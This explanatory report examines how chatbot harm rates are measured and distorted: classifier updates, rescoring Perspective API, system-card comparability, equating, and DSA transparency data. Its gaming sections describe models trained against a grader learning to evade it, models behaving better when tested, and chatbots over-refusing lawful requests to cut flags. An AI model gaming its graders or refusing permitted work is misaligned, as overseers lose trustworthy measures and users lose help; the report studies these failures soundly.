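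A classifier update alone can look like an improvement in safety. In the million-reply example, the classifier catches 80 percent of breaches and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless replies. If the vendor releases a new version on 1 July that catches the same share of breaches but wrongly flags only 0.2 percent of harmless replies, the reported harm rate will fall even if the share of replies that are breaches stays the same.

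| | Breaches | Correct flags | False flags | Reported rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| June, old version | 2,000 | 1,600 | 4,990 | 0.659% |
| July, new version, same number of breaches | 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,996 | 0.360% |
| July, new version, twice as many breaches | 4,000 | 3,200 | 1,992 | 0.519% |

The reported rate falls by 45 percent if the chatbot behaves exactly as before, and by 21 percent even if it breaks the law twice as often. The new version is a better classifier. With the same number of breaches, its precision in July would be 44 percent instead of 24 percent. But a regulator who compared the June and July figures would wrongly conclude that the chatbot had become safer.

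### Perspective API

The best-documented case is Perspective API, a toxicity classifier launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It was free and fast, worked in 18 languages and at its peak processed 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) identifies 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers compared it with other classifiers or labelled datasets in 83 of these papers, used it to evaluate language models in 61, to study online discussion in 50 and to filter training data in 29, and examined the tool itself in 18.

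Jigsaw's engineering manager said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and remove harmful training data. Using one classifier for both jobs can hide its errors. If it wrongly removes a dialect from the training data and then scores the resulting model, the score won't reflect how badly the model handles that dialect.

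Jigsaw published more about its tool than most vendors do, including model cards and some of its own findings of bias. But it retrained the model without publishing version numbers or a list of changes. It announced some updates in an online group and said it could not announce them all. Users could not go back to an earlier version.

Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so abuse in the third paragraph of a long chatbot reply could go unscored. Its documentation did not mention this limit. Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be rude and to seem likely to drive people away, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, the people who labelled the training data could call a comment toxic if it met only one of these conditions.

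### The same text, scored again

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of API updates by rescoring old text. The text had not changed, so any difference in scores had to come from the API.

They started with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic text. Its creators had scored the sentences with Perspective by September 2020, chosen 25,000 from each quarter of its 0-to-1 scale, and split each one into a prompt, which a model has to continue, and an ending.

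When Pozzobon and colleagues scored the collection again in February 2023, only 5,228 sentences were still in the top quarter, and 48,600 were in the bottom quarter. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5, the usual threshold for calling a text toxic, fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46 percent, although the paper gives it as 49. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way.

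Many of the largest changes look like corrections. A sentence introducing Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, went from 0.87 to 0.01, and a question about developing an "IoT product" went from 0.78 to 0.02. Some prompts with unusual compound swearwords went from low scores to high ones. But these are extreme cases, and the experiment included no new human labels, so it measured how much the scores changed but not how much more accurate they became.

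The changes also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a Stanford benchmark, had 37 language models each write five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts. Its maintainers added models over several months, scored each with the version of Perspective then in use, and left the old scores in place. In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the continuations. The share counted as toxic changed for 13 models, which shifted the ranks of 24.

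OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place because its toxic share fell from 10.7 to 9.0 percent. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 stayed at 10.1 percent but fell three places as other models' shares fell. The least toxic models, many of them from Cohere, where Pozzobon and colleagues worked, hardly moved. Ranks changed most among models with similar scores, so a buyer choosing between the best and worst models would have made the same choice with either set of scores. HELM had been running for only about six months at the time.

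Old scores can also make a new safety technique look better than it is. UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, had a published score of 33.2 percent on a measure of worst-case toxicity. Rescoring the same text a few months later gave 23.6 percent. If a new method scored 28 percent on the current API, a researcher who compared it with the published figure would claim an improvement over UDDIA, even though the new method was worse.

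Mixing classifier versions within one test causes a similar problem. Researchers often report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. Pozzobon and colleagues found that models looked less toxic when the continuations had new scores but the prompts had old ones. This is probably because the "toxic" group still contained sentences like the one about the football club, which rarely lead to an offensive continuation.

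### The end of the service

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites falling demand for a standalone tool and new priorities at Jigsaw, and says Jigsaw will not directly help users move to a replacement. After that date, researchers can't rescore old text with Perspective, so they can't use rescoring to correct a study that mixed scores from several versions.

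Before the closure, Hartmann and colleagues used Perspective to score 5.9 million text snippets from 77 public datasets and released the results. Anyone developing a new classifier can run it on the same texts and compare its scores with Perspective's. The archive contains record identifiers and scores but not the texts. Users have to get those from the original datasets, and some may no longer be available. Because Perspective provides no version number, the archive also records the time of each query. The queries ran between May and August 2026, and if Jigsaw updated the model during those months, the archive contains scores from more than one version.

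They also propose ten requirements for a measurement tool that researchers could share.

| Requirement | What the tool's maintainers should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Give each release a version that people can cite, and record the model, dataset and metric behind every result |
| Validity | State what the tool measures, and where it stops being reliable |
| Contextuality | Let users supply the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
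| Uncertainty | Return a score that reflects how much people agree |
| Multilinguality | Test the tool and report its performance separately in each language |
| Independence | Keep the tool open-source, free of vendors' control and separate from the systems it evaluates |
| Transparency | Open the model, training data and labelling instructions to outside audit |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with the communities it affects, and preserve their disagreements |
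| Accountability | Publish what independent auditors find and what has changed in response |
| Sustainability | Spread the funding so that one funder's exit cannot end the service |

No available classifier meets both the reproducibility and validity requirements, according to Hartmann and colleagues. OpenAI may change the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest" in its moderation service, but its documentation also uses a dated name, "omni-moderation-2024-09-26", which a firm could record with its results. Classifiers with downloadable weights are easier to freeze, but when they work from a written policy, the firm also has to keep the version of the policy it used.

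The requirements are a proposal, and nobody has yet built a tool that tests them. Two of them can conflict with privacy. To judge context, the tool needs information about who is speaking to whom, and to allow a proper audit, its maintainers have to publish details about the people who labelled the data. Funding is also an obstacle, because research grants rarely last as long as the tool would need to be maintained.

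Versioning is much easier. The maintainers of lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program for testing language models, already raise a test's version number and record the reason whenever a change affects its results. Meta also set a precedent for handing a tool over in 2022, when it transferred its testing platform Dynabench to the non-profit MLCommons instead of closing it.

Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw let outsiders study it. Hartmann and colleagues caution that closed competitors have no comparable record, so the volume of criticism does not show that Perspective was worse.

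### Scores from one system card to the next

AI companies change their safety tests between models, which is why OpenAI warns against comparing scores from separate system cards. To allow a comparison, its card for GPT-6 Astra includes results for some earlier models alongside Astra's. The earlier models' scores may differ from those OpenAI published at launch, partly because it tested the latest versions of those models, so a change in an old model's score can come from the model as well as from the test.

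Some series of results end because the vendor stops running the test. OpenAI dropped two tests of hidden malicious instructions because recent models did too well on them. A regulator checking whether models had improved on those tests over three years would have no figure for Astra.

OpenAI also revised the Astra card after publishing it. On 22 September 2026, it reported that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and it added Astra's results on the new versions to an appendix. Readers now have one model's results on both versions of a test, but that is not enough to convert every older score. In the HELM experiment, the same change of classifier did not affect most models' scores but lowered one model's by 16 percent.

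Google reports its automated safety results as differences from a previous model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) says its results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards because the company refined its automated tests to reduce false positives and negatives and updated the questions. Google DeepMind's earlier *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* has the same note.

Gemini 3.7 Flash was 1.17 percentage points worse than Gemini 3.6 Flash on the main text safety test. Without a starting figure, a reader can't tell whether failures more than doubled, from 1 to 2.17 percent, or rose only slightly, from 20 to 21.17 percent. Google DeepMind reviewed the losses by hand and found them overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious.

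Adding up such differences does not produce a reliable long-term trend. Suppose one card reports that model B fails 2 points less often than model A, and the next reports that model C fails 1 point more often than B. If the company changed the grader between the two cards, C may not be 1 point better than A, as the sum suggests. On the new grader, B might have been only half a point better than A, which would make C half a point worse than A.

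Anthropic reports in its Claude Sonnet 5 system card that it updated a set of test conversations about tracking and surveillance to keep up with new threats. It also describes Sonnet 5's overall performance as comparable to Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The two models' surveillance results can be soundly compared only if both models were tested on the new conversations and the same grader scored both.

All three companies had good reasons to change their tests, since an old test may miss new threats or be too easy. The notes from OpenAI and Google are better than none, but only the company that ran the tests can compare results across versions, because it holds the old answers and graders.

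### Ways to keep a series comparable

There are four main remedies, and a firm can combine them.

| Remedy | What it makes possible | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen version | Scoring every period with the same classifier | The vendor has to keep an old model running, and its errors remain |
| Rescored archive | Recalculating old rates with the new classifier | The firm has to store old content, some of which is private or illegal |
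| Overlap period | Estimating the effect of an update on current content | The firm has to run both versions for a time |
| Human-labelled anchor set | Measuring each version's errors on the same items | The firm has to pay for labels, protect the set and update it |

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks such as HELM keep a small, fixed control set. The maintainers should rescore it each time they add a model. If its scores change, they should rescore all the earlier models, and mark or remove the results of any they can't rescore. The control set needs no human labels because it is only meant to detect a change. It can't show whether the old or new version of the classifier is more accurate.

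Exam boards have long faced a similar problem. If this year's students average 60 on an exam and last year's averaged 65, this year's students may be weaker or the questions may be harder. To find out, the board can include some of the same questions in both exams. If both years do equally well on the shared questions, the new exam was probably harder, and the board can adjust the scores. The board can also give both exams to the same group of students. Testing specialists call the adjustment equating.

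During an overlap period, both classifiers score the same content, like giving both exams to one group. Suppose the chatbot company runs both versions on its replies in June and only the new one in July, when the number of breaches rises to 2,500.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---:|---:|
| June, 2,000 breaches | 6,590 flags (0.659%) | 3,596 flags (0.360%) |
| July, 2,500 breaches | Not run | 3,995 flags (0.400%) |

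The overlap lets the company compare the rates on the same basis and report an 11 percent rise, from 0.360 to 0.400 percent. Without it, the company would report a 39 percent fall, from 0.659 to 0.400 percent.

To continue the old series, the company can add the June difference to the July figure:

July rate on the old scale = 0.400 + (0.659 − 0.360) = 0.699 percent

If the company had kept running the old version, it would indeed have reported 0.699 percent. Adding a constant works here because the update removed false flags on harmless replies, and there were almost as many harmless replies in July as in June. Multiplying by the ratio of the June rates gives 0.400 × 0.659/0.360, or about 0.732 percent, which is too high. Multiplying would have been right if the update had changed recall and the false-positive rate in the same proportion. A second overlap month with a different rate would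 help the company choose between adding and multiplying.

The correction makes the two periods comparable but does not remove the classifiers' errors. Actual breaches rose by 25 percent, while the measured rate rose by 11 percent on the new scale and 6 percent on the old one.

The correction can also become outdated if the mix of languages changes. Suppose the old version flagged 2.66 percent of German replies and 0.66 percent of English ones, as in the earlier example of uneven errors, and the update lowered the German rate to match the English one. If a tenth of replies were in German during the overlap, the correction would be 0.2 percentage points. If German later grew to a fifth of replies, the company would need a correction of 0.4 points. It should therefore estimate a separate correction for each language.

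Running both versions on the same human-labelled anchor set shows why they differ. On 10,000 harmless replies, the old version should wrongly flag about 50 and the new one about 20, a fall of 0.3 percentage points in the false-positive rate. If all 20 are among the 50, the margin of error is about 0.11 points, compared with about 0.16 if each version were tested on a separate sample of 10,000.

Measuring recall is harder because breaches are rare. If the company takes them from its moderation records, most will be breaches that the old classifier caught, which makes the old version's recall look higher than it was. The company also has to keep the anchor set out of the vendor's training data. Otherwise, the new version may score well only because it was trained on the same examples.

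Equating works only when both exams test the same skill. No adjustment can turn a mathematics score into a history score, and no overlap correction can turn a rate for threats into a rate that also covers insults. When a policy changes, the company can have reviewers relabel old items and publish a revised series, or start a new series and mark the break. (A company may also redefine a metric deliberately to make it look better.)

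### When a frozen classifier goes stale

The main argument against freezing a classifier is that people change how they write. Hartmann and colleagues accept that new slurs and coded language gave Jigsaw good reason to retrain Perspective, but object to how it managed and announced the updates. Freezing the 2020 version would have made scores easier to compare, but it would have kept text about the football club among the sentences scored as most toxic.

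Keeping the same classifier can also hide a worsening problem. Suppose the chatbot company keeps its old version for a year while users find coded requests that get the chatbot to give unlawful replies in the same code. Breaches rise from 2,000 to 3,000 a month, but the classifier's recall falls from 80 to 50 percent. The classifier then flags 1,500 breaches and 4,985 harmless replies a month, and the reported rate falls slightly, from 0.659 to 0.649 percent. The change in content has altered the classifier's error rates even though the classifier is the same.

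This is a strong argument against using a frozen classifier for moderation, where missing new forms of abuse harms users directly. It is a weaker argument against using one for reporting, because a firm can update its moderation classifier every day and run a frozen copy on a sample to produce the published rate. The firm could replace the reporting version once a year, after running the old and new versions together for a period, and have reviewers label some recent content each quarter to check the classifier's recall. In the example, reviewers with a sample of 200 recent breaches would find that the classifier now catches about 100 of them instead of 160, a drop much too large to be due to chance. They would have to label a lot of content to find those 200 breaches.

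For new research, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers reported alongside them. They would use the Perspective archive only for historical comparison. A platform that estimates prevalence from reviewers' judgments, as YouTube does, depends much less on the classifier's version, but it still has to pay for new labels every quarter and mark when its policy changed.

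## How a reported rate can be gamed

A harm rate can become misleading once people have a reason to lower it, even if the classifier and the policy stay the same. Campbell's law, which the social scientist Donald Campbell set out in the 1970s, is that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 article on British monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. The popular version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase.

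One of Campbell's examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that the police solve. Officers could raise it by not recording complaints they were unlikely to solve, which made the rate misleading. Prosecutors also gave burglars lighter sentences for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and some apparently confessed to crimes they had not committed, so the pursuit of a higher rate corrupted justice too. Pursuing a lower harm rate could likewise distort both the figure and the chatbot's behavior. A company could leave some breaches out of the count, or make its chatbot refuse nurses' questions about overdoses because the classifier tends to flag the answers.

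Both laws can hold even when nobody is dishonest. A manager might raise the classifier's threshold for flagging because the rate looks bad. At another company, an engineer might try ten changes to the chatbot each week and keep the one that gets the fewest flags. The engineer may sincerely want a safer chatbot, and some of the changes will make it safer, but others will only reduce the number of flags. Both companies' rates fall, and nobody can tell from the rates alone which company meant to mislead.

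### One classifier as filter and judge

Suppose the chatbot company starts using its classifier as a filter. It blocks the 6,590 replies that the classifier flags, and users receive the other 993,410. At the end of the month, the company runs the same classifier, with the same threshold, over the replies that users received. The classifier flags none of them, because the filter removed everything it would flag. The company reports a harm rate of zero, but 0.04 percent of the replies users received were breaches, the 400 that the classifier missed.

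The filter is useful, since it cut the breaches that reached users from 2,000 to 400. But the company would have reported zero with any classifier.

| Classifier used for both jobs | Breaches that reach users | Harmless replies blocked | Reported rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% recall, 0.5% false positives | 400 | 4,990 | 0% |
| 10% recall, 0.5% false positives | 1,800 | 4,990 | 0% |
| 90% recall, 2% false positives | 200 | 19,960 | 0% |
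| Flags nothing | 2,000 | 0 | 0% |

The result is the same if the chatbot rewrites each blocked reply until one passes. Suppose a request gets an unlawful reply half the time. With the original classifier, about 17 percent of the replies that pass will be unlawful, and the reported rate will still be zero.

Scoring the replies with another vendor's classifier would remove the circularity but could make the company look much worse than it is. If the second classifier had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would flag 320 of the remaining breaches and about 4,965 harmless replies. The reported rate would rise from zero to 0.53 percent, when the true rate is 0.04 percent. Such a company has little incentive to switch, even if it set up the arrangement in good faith.

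A weaker form of this circularity can occur in training. According to CSET's translation of China's standard for generative AI, developers generally use classification models both to filter training data and to assess a model's output. If one classifier does both jobs, a type of harmful content it misses can stay in the training data, reappear in the model's answers and pass the technical check.

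### Training against the grader

A developer can also train the chatbot to avoid flags. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Here the training rewards fewer flags, although the developer wants fewer breaches. The invented figures below show how the number of flags and the number of breaches can diverge in a million replies.

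| | Breaches | Breaches flagged | Harmless replies flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 2,000 | 1,600 | 4,990 | 0.659% |
| After some training | 1,200 | 600 | 1,400 | 0.200% |
| After much more training | 1,500 | 150 | 150 | 0.030% |

The first round of training helps users, though less than one would infer from the reported rate. In the second round, breaches increase by a quarter while the reported rate falls by 85 percent, because the chatbot has learned to phrase unlawful replies in ways that the classifier doesn't recognise. The classifier's recall drops from 80 percent to 50 percent after the first round and 10 percent after the second. A firm that applied the Rogan–Gladen correction with the original error rates would get −0.38 percent after the first round and −0.59 percent after the second. Since a true rate can't be negative, the firm would at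 least have a sign that the error rates had changed.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a proxy score diverges from the score it is meant to predict when a model is optimized against the proxy. They used reward models, which predict which of two answers people would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, they had a large "gold" reward model label pairs of answers in place of people, then trained smaller proxy models on those labels. As they optimized language models against the proxies, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

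One way to optimize is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The gold score then follows the formula

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it as *d* grows. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, picking the best of 10 answers would improve the gold score by 0.90, the best of 1,000 by 1.25 and the best of 60,000 by only 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

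Larger proxy models and more training data led to better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, so a firm that trains a grader on a few hundred labels risks the same result.

A newer study puts a limit on the benefit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the true gain is roughly proportional to

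√min(log M, K)

where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and *K* is the KL divergence, their measure of optimization effort. Once *K* passes about log *M*, more optimization brings no further true gain and may do damage. Collecting more data raises the limit only slowly. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 25 percent.

Both studies used a model in place of people and measured the general quality of answers, not their safety. A safety grader trained on human labels is a similar proxy, so the same pattern is likely, but further training could start to do harm at a quite different point.

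### Practising on the test

The Chinese standard suggests that developers use a bank of safety test questions to optimize the model and then test it again. Fixing the failures a test finds is sensible, but if the second test uses the same questions, it can't show how the model handles new ones. The standard's instructions for building the assessment's question bank don't require developers to keep those questions out of training.

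Suppose a model fails 300 of the 2,000 questions in a bank, or 15 percent. The developer trains it on those 300 until it answers them all safely, but the training hardly generalizes, so the model still fails 13 percent of new questions. When tested again on the same bank, the model passes 100 percent of the questions. If the developer replaces 200 questions in the monthly update, the expected pass rate is 98.7 percent. On an entirely new bank, it would be 87 percent, below the standard's 90 percent mark.

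Campbell described a similar case in the schools of Texarkana, where private contractors earned money according to how much their pupils' test scores improved. An outside evaluator found that the contractors had taught the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors pointed out in their defense that the agreed goal was to raise scores on that test.

### Apologies and paraphrases

Optimization can also teach a model to write in a style that graders score favorably. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested how 11 language models judge the safety of answers. In one test, the judges compared each answer with a copy that differed only in opening with an apology and a claim that the chatbot could not respond, so the correct verdict was a tie.

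Nine of the 11 judges clearly preferred the version with the apology. For GPT-4 Turbo, that version's wins exceeded its losses by 97 percent of all comparisons. Command R strongly preferred the version without the apology, and Command R Plus was nearly neutral.

A second test compared answers from two different models and added the apology to all of one model's answers. This raised that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points, enough to make the less safe of two similar models look safer. Swapping the order of the two answers changed some win rates by almost 30 points.

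Wordiness had much less effect, although many researchers believe that language models favour longer answers. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant lengthened answers without changing their meaning, win rates moved by less than 2.5 points. In the test with near-identical answers, the judges that had a clear preference mostly favoured the shorter version.

Checking a judge against human labels may not reveal a bias towards apologies. Safe answers often begin with an apology, so a judge that rewards apologies will match the labels much of the time. In this study, judges that agreed more often with the human labels were not consistently harder to mislead.

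The judges were models from 2023 and 2024 that compared pairs of answers, so the sizes of these effects don't carry over directly to a harm rate. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used newer judges and yes-or-no questions. They had a language model rewrite each of 300 answers about decisions and advice in ten ways, for example more formally or more cautiously, while keeping the facts and the overall assessment. Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety verdicts on different versions of the same answer matched 78 percent of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5's matched 85 percent of the time. The other four judges were at least 97 percent consistent, partly because they called almost every answer safe. If a judge is inconsistent, a developer could lower the harm rate by keeping whichever wording passes, without changing the advice.

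### Choosing what to report

A company can also lower its rate without changing the chatbot, most simply by raising the threshold. For the same million replies, the classifier's results might be as follows.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Flags | Reported rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 90% | 2% | 21,760 | 2.18% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.5% | 6,590 | 0.66% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 0.1% | 2,198 | 0.22% |
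| 0.9 | 30% | 0.01% | 700 | 0.07% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the reported rate by almost 90 percent. A company could defend any of these thresholds. A low one suits a queue for human review, where misses are a serious problem, and a high one suits automatic suspensions, where false alarms are. The choice of threshold alone is not evidence of bad faith, but a company that sees all four rates before choosing will be tempted to pick the threshold that gives the lowest rate.

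The choice of vendor and definition can matter even more. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also had their six judges sort about 300 requests for decisions and advice into safe, unsafe and dual-use, meaning the request could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Counting only the unsafe requests as harmful gives harm rates from 1 percent with Command-A to 29 percent with Gemini. Counting dual-use requests too gives rates from 19 percent with Llama 3.3 to 87 percent with Gemma 3. Someone who could choose both the judge and the definition could report a rate as low as 1 percent or as high as 87 percent for the same requests.

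A developer can also lower the reported rate by changing the test set. If its model fails 100 of 1,000 hard questions, adding 1,000 easy ones that the model passes halves the failure rate. The developer can also repeat the test with different questions and report only the best result. A model that gives harmful answers to 11 percent of questions should fail a test that allows 10 percent, but on 1,000 randomly chosen questions it will pass by luck about one time in six. With five such sets of questions, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 60 percent.

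A company can also lower its reported rate by choosing when the reporting period starts. If a new chatbot breaks the rules in 1 percent of replies in December and 0.2 percent from January, a period that starts in January leaves out the worst month. An unannounced update to the vendor's classifier can have a similar effect without any choice by the company.

The most direct remedy is for the company to commit to a classifier, threshold, definition, test set and reporting period before it sees any results. It can also publish the rate at several thresholds, so it gains nothing by picking one.

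### Safetywashing

A company can report an accurate score but take the wrong kind of credit for it, by presenting general gains in AI capability as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues call this practice safetywashing (*Safetywashing*, 2024). To find out which safety benchmarks make it possible, they gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100 percent would mean the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

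| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---:|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attacks | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
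| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half the benchmarks largely tracked capability. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5 percent between math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same skills.

Even two measures of the same property can differ in how closely they correlate with accuracy. Across the chat models, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had only a 20.1 percent correlation. A developer who reported the Brier score could present a more accurate model as a better calibrated one.

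A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. If a more capable chatbot really gives dangerous advice less often, users benefit whatever the cause, and the lower harm rate correctly measures their exposure. But the lower rate does not support a claim that the company's safety work caused the improvement. Suppose a model scores 80 on a safety benchmark and its predecessor scored 70. If other models as capable as the new one average 79, special safety work probably accounts for at most a small part of the gain.

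The 26 models also ranged from very small to large, which makes strong correlations easier to find than among the leading models alone. Scores on the jailbreak tests, which most resemble attack success rates, did not improve with capability, so this criticism applies less to harm rates from red teaming.

Ren and colleagues suggest three causes of safetywashing: people tend to assume that anything from a safety team is about safety, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants from funders who care about safety. They don't measure how common each is. A company can also choose a poor benchmark by mistake.

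They recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. Two years later, most of the benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review still relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates, which by themselves don't show how much of an improvement comes from capability.

### How much the remedies help

Some defenders of targets reply that a gamed number can still be informative. Gao and colleagues give a mathematical version of this argument. If a grader's score is true quality plus independent random noise, and both follow a normal distribution, then

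expected gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If noise accounts for a quarter of the total variance, an answer that scores one point higher should be 0.75 points better on average. The score exaggerates the improvement, but average quality still rises with it. In the experiments, however, quality eventually fell as the score rose, so the proxies' errors can't all have been noise of this kind. The argument is therefore fairly strong after light optimization, such as a single round of training, but weak when a company has spent years lowering the same number.

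A second grader that the developer never uses in training can show when optimization has gone too far. In the experiments, the gold model was this second grader, and the growing gap between its scores and the proxy's revealed the problem. But a held-out grader helps only if its weaknesses differ from those of the grader used in training. Nine of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's 11 judges favoured apologies, so a developer who trained a model against one of them and tested it with another would probably not notice that the model had merely learned to apologize. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined the votes of three judges, chosen partly because their biases offset each other. This made the verdicts much more robust, but apologies and the order of the answers still influenced them somewhat.

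Secret test questions prevent the kind of cheating that happened in Texarkana. They do less against a model that has learned what the grader rewards, because opening with an apology improves the grade on any question. Secret questions also become less useful each time the developer sees a result. If 100 versions of a model all have a true failure rate of 10 percent, and the developer tests each on the same 1,000 secret questions and keeps the best, that version's measured failure rate will typically be about 7.6 percent. Some models may also behave better when they detect a test, which would make the measured rate too low even if nobody tried to influence it.

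Random human audits are the best protection against the circular case, because the classifier plays no part in choosing or judging the sample. If lawyers label 30,000 of the replies that users received, they should find about 12 breaches. The company would then have to replace its reported zero with an estimate of about 0.04 percent, with a 95 percent range of roughly 0.02 to 0.07 percent. An audit of the blocked replies would also show how many harmless ones users never received. If the company trains the chatbot or the filter on audited replies, it must use different replies for the next audit, because better results on the same ones might not mean fewer breaches elsewhere.

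## How outsiders can check a reported rate

A random human audit requires the replies that users received, and usually only the company has them. Regulators, researchers and the public must rely on what the company publishes, what the law requires it to disclose and what they can observe by using the service. No single check can prove a harm rate valid, but each supplies some of the evidence that Cronbach, Meehl and their successors asked for.

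### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | A check on a chatbot's harm rate | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the construct | Compare the classifier's categories with the legal definition, clause by clause | The law covers fraud and no category does |
| Agreement with an independent measure | Have lawyers label a random sample of the same replies | The two rates differ by more than chance allows |
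| Separation from unrelated traits | Compare the flags on a reply with those on a longer version that has the same meaning | Length alone raises the rate |
| Relation to real outcomes | Compare changes in the rate with upheld complaints per user | Upheld complaints triple while the rate falls |
| Effects of using the number | Track refusals of lawful requests after fines depend on the rate | The rate falls and the chatbot stops answering nurses |

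Coverage is the easiest to check because a lawyer can do it using only the published taxonomy. Agreement with a second measure is more persuasive, if the two don't share the same errors.

Outcomes and effects are harder to interpret. The number of complaints depends partly on how easy the complaint form is to find. To show that a fine caused extra refusals, a researcher would need a comparison, such as the same chatbot in a country where no fine depends on the rate.

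### Two records of the same moderation

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report their moderation in both their transparency reports and the DSA Transparency Database. Trujillo and colleagues tested whether the two records agree by counting, in each, the actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms of service. They used eight platforms' reports and 630 million database entries for the second half of 2025. In principle, the two counts should be equal.

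| | Database | Report | Report ÷ database |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million | 0.93 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 million | 48.25 million | 0.99 |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million | 1.05 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million | 1.09 |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million | 1.5 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million | 27 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million | 29 |
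| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | about 180 |
| X | None | 20.87 million | – |

Some of the gaps may have a lawful explanation. Article 17 of the Act, quoted in BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), exempts platforms from giving reasons when they act against deceptive high-volume commercial content, which would include much spam. YouTube could therefore count millions of spam comments in its report and correctly send nothing about them to the database. Trujillo and colleagues don't test this explanation.

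Late entries probably explain less. TikTok's entries arrived a median of 17.6 days after the decision, so some of December's decisions reached the database in January. But some of June's decisions would have reached it in July, which should offset most of the effect.

X sent the database about 218,000 entries, all about illegal content, and labelled almost all of them as synthetic media. According to these entries, X made practically all the decisions without automation, on the same day that users posted the content. Trujillo and colleagues consider that implausible. They rated X's entries the worst of the eight platforms' but its report among the best, and suspect that separate teams prepare the two.

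Totals that nearly match can hide other disagreements. YouTube's two totals for advertisements differ by 1.5 percent, but the two records give very different shares of automated actions. On the statistical scale that Trujillo and colleagues used, the difference is as large as that between 100 and 54 percent. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no database entry as fully automated, so an outsider couldn't identify the decisions behind the platforms' accuracy figures.

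Even perfect agreement between a company's report and a database of its decisions would be weak evidence that a harm rate is valid. If the chatbot company blocked its 6,590 flagged replies, reported them all and sent the database 6,590 entries, the counts would match exactly, even though 4,990 of the blocks were mistakes and both records left out the 400 missed breaches. Facebook's totals nearly match, but it reported a recall of only 0.52. The database also contains only information about the decisions, not the posts themselves, so nobody can use it to judge whether a decision was right.

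Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), who proposed this kind of cross-check, make the same distinction in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*. Comparing two self-reported sources tests whether they are consistent with each other, not whether they are accurate. A large mismatch is more informative than a match, because it means either that one of the figures is wrong or that they count different things. Either way, a regulator has a specific question to ask the company.

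### Instagram's first four reports

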